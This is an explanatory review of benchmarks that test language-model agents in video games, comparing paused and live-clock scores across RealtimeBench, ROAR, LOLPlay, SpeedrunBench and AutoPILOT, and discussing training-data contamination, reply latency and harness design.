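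lmgame-Bench, which like Orak appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, covers six games. According to Fujinuma and colleagues, it supplies aids for perception and memory, standardizes the prompts and screens for contamination, meaning game content that the model saw in training. The game advances only after the model replies. A score from Orak or lmgame-Bench is therefore evidence of how well a model chooses actions when it has a good description of the game and as much time as it wants. It is no evidence of how the model would do if it had to hurry.

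### Speed as the goal: SpeedrunBench

Fujinuma and colleagues' frame counts for Pokémon Blue come from SpeedrunBench, which covers nine games and compares an agent's time to reach a goal with the human record. The models played those runs from screenshots, in one of the benchmark's three settings.

In the other two settings, the model writes a complete list of button presses instead of playing live, and software replays the list from the start of the game. The games are deterministic, so the same presses always give the same result. The model is then told whether the run reached the goal and how many frames it took, and it has 200 turns to improve the list. It starts either from nothing or from a slow run that already works.

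In a level of SuperTux, an open-source game similar to Super Mario, five models did worse when they started from a working run than when they started from nothing. They finished in 1,918 to 2,432 frames from nothing, but took 8,412 to 9,428 when they began with a run of 9,498 frames. With that run, they kept making small repairs to a bad route instead of finding a much better one.

The number of attempts mattered even more. When the researchers let models test up to 200 candidates per turn, DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved on the slow starting run and finished in 1,847 frames, within 7% of the human record. GLM 5.2 came within 3% of the human record in a level of Super Mario Land, after 220,000 attempts over about 114 hours. No model beat a human record, and the models remained far behind in longer games such as Pokémon.

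These scores measure how well a model improves a plan by experiment, and they depend heavily on the budget for experiments. They do not measure perception, because the model needs no images to edit a list of button presses, or quick reactions, because the game stands still between attempts. The speedrun track of the PokéAgent Challenge did include thinking time, because the clock ran during each reply.

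### Games the model already knows

Screening for contamination matters most in famous games. Fujinuma and colleagues tried to measure contamination's effect by pairing Pokémon with Tuxemon, an open-source game with similar rules that training text probably covers much less. Ten models started from a recorded run to the first gym in each game and tried to make it faster. Models that did better in one game did not tend to do better in the other (rank correlation −0.18). They see this as consistent with contamination.

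The correlation is weak evidence because no model shortened the Pokémon run by more than 1%, so the Pokémon ranking depends on tiny differences. With only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5. It is more telling that all ten models produced a slightly faster Pokémon run, while four never produced a run of their own that reached the Tuxemon gym. Familiarity with Pokémon could explain this, but Tuxemon might just be harder to edit.

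Benchmark designers can also avoid the problem by changing the test. MineExplorer dropped tasks that depend on Minecraft's peculiar rules, and ROAR, a shooting game built as a benchmark, comes with an editor that generates new maps.

### What ten seconds of thinking costs

When a game keeps running while an agent thinks, the agent makes fewer decisions and bases each one on an outdated state of the game.

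Suppose the opponent acts once a second. One agent replies after one second and picks a good action 60% of the time, while another takes ten seconds and picks a good action 90% of the time. If the game pauses while each agent thinks, the slower agent is better.

If the game doesn't pause, the opponent acts ten times during each of the slow agent's replies. If each of these actions has a 10% chance of making the agent's choice useless, for instance because the target has moved, the choice is still useful after ten actions with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The slow agent's action is therefore good and still useful 0.9 × 0.35 ≈ 31% of the time, compared with 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% for the quick agent. In a five-minute match, the quick agent also makes 300 decisions, while the slow one makes 30.

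The result depends on how quickly the situation changes. If each opponent action spoils the choice with probability *c*, the two agents' decisions are equally good when

0.9 · (1 − *c*)¹⁰ = 0.6 · (1 − *c*)

which gives *c* ≈ 4.4%. Below that, the slow agent still makes better individual decisions, though it makes far fewer. An agent can also spread the cost of thinking by getting more than one action out of each reply, as TextStarCraft II does with its action queue.

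### The same games, paused and running

In *The World Won't Wait* (2026), Pan, Li and colleagues measured this effect by running identical tasks with the game paused and with it running. VideoGameBench had already let models play its ten games live, but Pan and colleagues classify its comparison with paused play as partial. Their benchmark, RealtimeBench, covers six kinds of simple game. It describes the state of the game in text and lists the legal actions. While the model replies, the game continues with the last action the model chose.

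A score of 100 means reaching a fixed target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake. The table compares GPT-6.1 Sol, which averaged 19 seconds per reply, with JEV, the fast model from JEV-Star, which took about half a second.

| Game | GPT-6.1 Sol, paused | GPT-6.1 Sol, running | JEV, paused | JEV, running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.2 | 6.2 | 29.3 | 21.8 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 0.1 | 39.7 | 15.0 |
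| Tetris | 57.1 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 17.7 |
| Temple (running past obstacles) | 43.9 | 0.6 | 25.7 | 10.9 |
| River (steering and shooting) | 38.0 | 0.1 | 41.6 | 8.6 |
| Bird (flying through gaps) | 33.2 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Average | 43.9 | 1.5 | 28.3 | 13.5 |

In Snake, GPT-6.1 Sol collected about 36 pieces of food per game when the game waited for its replies, but only one piece in ten games when it did not. The snake moves 1.5 times a second and the model's median reply took 14 seconds, so the snake made about 21 moves in a straight line before the model could turn it. Several other models had the same live score, which is probably what a snake that never turns would get.

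JEV's score in Bird did not drop against the live clock, perhaps because each of its choices there is a schedule of wing flaps that continues between replies. In the other games, replying quickly was not enough to score well. Ten models, including JEV, replied in under a second on average, but their average scores ranged from 1.7 to 16.6.

The researchers also chose the speed of the "live" games. They ran Temple at 30% to 70% of its original speed, and a faster clock would have lowered most scores further. JEV's average fell to about 6.6 when the games ran twice as fast. A live score therefore measures a model's play at one pace, which is not the pace human players of the original game face.

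Pan and colleagues then used the slow model to coach the fast one. Between games, GPT-6.1 Sol studied JEV's failures, tried alternatives in paused copies, and wrote short instructions, such as to keep an escape route in Snake. JEV then played alone with these instructions. After two rounds, its average rose from 13.5 to 24.2, with gains in all six games, at a total cost of about $24. Instructions that GPT-6.1 Sol wrote without any practice did not help, and the average was 13.1.

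The same instructions also raised the average of three other models, but unevenly. StartLux 4B went from 12.2 to 25.1, and about four-fifths of that gain came from Temple. StartLux 27B got worse in Tetris and Temple. The researchers wrote the instructions for these six games and tested them on other levels of the same games, so the gains do not show that the models became better at real-time play in general.

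### ROAR: delay with teammates and opponents

*ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts four agents into a shooting game together. Depending on the level, the agents collect coins together, fight each other or fight in pairs. The software either waits for every agent or advances the game every 250 milliseconds, which is close to a human's reaction time, or every 40 milliseconds. An agent that has no new action ready stands still.

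The table shows scores in the cooperative level, where 1 is the maximum, over 20 games per setting.

| Player | Median reply time | Game waits | 250 ms steps | 40 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.2 s | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Rule-based bot | 0 s | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

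Gemini was by far the best player when the game was paused, but it did worse than two much smaller models when the game ran live. The smaller models' lead over Gemini could be due to chance at 250 milliseconds, but Qwen's lead is clear at 40 milliseconds. The simple bot beat every model at both live speeds.

Much of the drop probably comes from the rule that idle agents stand still. Given its reply time, Gemini acts on about one step in 13 when steps last 250 milliseconds, and one in 81 when they last 40 milliseconds. A decision to walk forward moves it for a single step, whereas in RealtimeBench it would keep walking until its next reply.

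Slow and fast models also differ in other ways, so Wang and colleagues tested delay directly by adding waiting time to Qwen 3.5 27B's replies. With 250-millisecond steps, its average score across the levels fell from 0.33 with no added delay to 0.29 with a quarter of a second, 0.18 with one second and 0.12 with three. One second of delay reduced the score by nearly half, although the model's decisions were no worse.

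However, the effect of a live clock depends on the game. Under the same clocks, Gemini's success rate stayed at 55% in a cooperative cooking game and fell only from 45% to 40% in a Minecraft building task, neither of which penalizes a player for pausing to think.

Scores on the competitive levels are harder to interpret because they only show how agents perform relative to each other at a given speed. Qwen 3.5 9B's score rose from 0.09 to 0.12 when the game no longer paused for the agents, most likely because its stronger opponents got worse.

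Aids that improve decisions can worsen play against a live clock by slowing replies. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini a harness with memory and several rounds of reasoning, which raised its median reply time from 3.2 to 5.9 seconds. It played better when the game waited, barely better at 250 milliseconds and worse at 40. Training the model avoids this problem because it does not lengthen replies. After reinforcement learning, the very small model Gemma 4 E4B improved its score on the single-player level from zero to 0.14 at 250 milliseconds and to 0.08 at 40. It had trained on that level, so the test shows little about other games.

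### League of Legends without a pause

*LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) tests three models in League of Legends, an online game in which each player controls one "champion". The benchmark has 36 tasks, such as reaching a certain level or destroying a turret, with time limits of 5 to 20 minutes. The models receive only screenshots and use a mouse and keyboard, and the game never pauses. Two experienced players together completed all the tasks.

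The models completed 40 of 324 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 9 of 36 tasks at both low and medium reasoning effort. Nearly all the successes involved collecting resources or developing the champion, and champions can make some of that progress passively. No model completed a task that required killing an enemy champion.

More reasoning did not help. At high effort, Astra's average reply took 16.7 seconds instead of 7.5, and it completed six tasks instead of nine, though a difference of three tasks could be due to chance. In the most extreme case, Astra saw its champion fighting monsters and took 145 seconds to reply. By then the champion had died and returned to base, and the click meant for the fight landed on a warning about inactivity.

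DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash replied in 2.8 seconds at low effort but completed only two tasks. In one recorded game, it repeatedly clicked in the wrong places in the shop. Yu did not run a paused version, so the scores measure performance on the whole task and do not separate the effect of delay from that of poor vision or planning.

### AutoPILOT: a program plays while the model thinks

In most harnesses, each model reply produces a single action. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also lets the model reply with a fixed sequence of key presses, or with a short Python program that reads the screen and plays by itself for up to two minutes. The program takes a step about every 0.4 seconds and can ask the model for help. It stops when it finishes, when the scene changes or when the time runs out, and the model then decides what to do next.

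In a spaceship shooter, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a program that found its ship by its blue pixels and the enemy's bullets by their red ones. The program moved away from nearby bullets while firing. After three losses, the agent won 86 seconds into the session.

AFK-Bench is a benchmark of 120 browser games, grouped by what happens to a player who does nothing. In 40 "hostile" games an idle player loses, in another 40 the game continues without harming the player, and the last 40 are turn-based. The table shows how often GPT-6.1 Sol won with each of three harnesses.

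| Harness | All games, paused | All games, running | Hostile games, running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, one action per reply | 51.7% | 38.9% | 17.5% |
| VISTA, which adds visual memory and inspection tools | 56.1% | 38.3% | 16.7% |
| AutoPILOT | 73.1% | 68.6% | 62.5% |

Better memory and vision made no difference when the games ran against a live clock, because each action was still based on an old screenshot. Removing AutoPILOT's programs and key sequences while keeping its other changes lowered the overall success rate to 45.8%. The harness also mattered more than the model in some comparisons. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with AutoPILOT won 39.2% of its games, about as many as the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol with VISTA.

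AutoPILOT's high score in hostile games depends on being able to retry. The game restarts after each loss, and a win on any attempt counts. On the first attempt, AutoPILOT won 11.7% of hostile games and VISTA won 8.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. With up to 20 restarts, AutoPILOT won 54.2% and VISTA 15.8%. The score mostly reflects how well the model improves a program after it fails, much as in *Compiled Agency*, and is little evidence that the model could handle a new threat the first time.

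The limit of 100 replies per game also lowered VISTA's success rate, since VISTA needs a reply for every action. Raising the limit to 300 increased its success rate from 37.5% to 55.0%, while AutoPILOT's rose only from 69.2% to 71.7%. At the higher limit, VISTA cost $5.28 per game.

More reasoning helped under AutoPILOT, unlike in League of Legends. Claude Opus 5.5 won 53.3% of its games at low effort and 69.2% at high effort. Zhao and colleagues explain that a longer reply produces a better program, which then plays many steps at full speed. This fits the ten-second example, where thinking takes less time per action if one reply covers many actions.

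The clearest evidence comes from GameWorld, a separate benchmark of 170 short browser-game tasks in which VISTA rarely ran out of replies. With the games paused, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 84.1% of the tasks with VISTA and 82.9% with AutoPILOT. With the games running, it completed 42.9% with VISTA and 80.0% with AutoPILOT. The model was the same throughout, so its live score with VISTA is a poor measure of how well it can play in real time.
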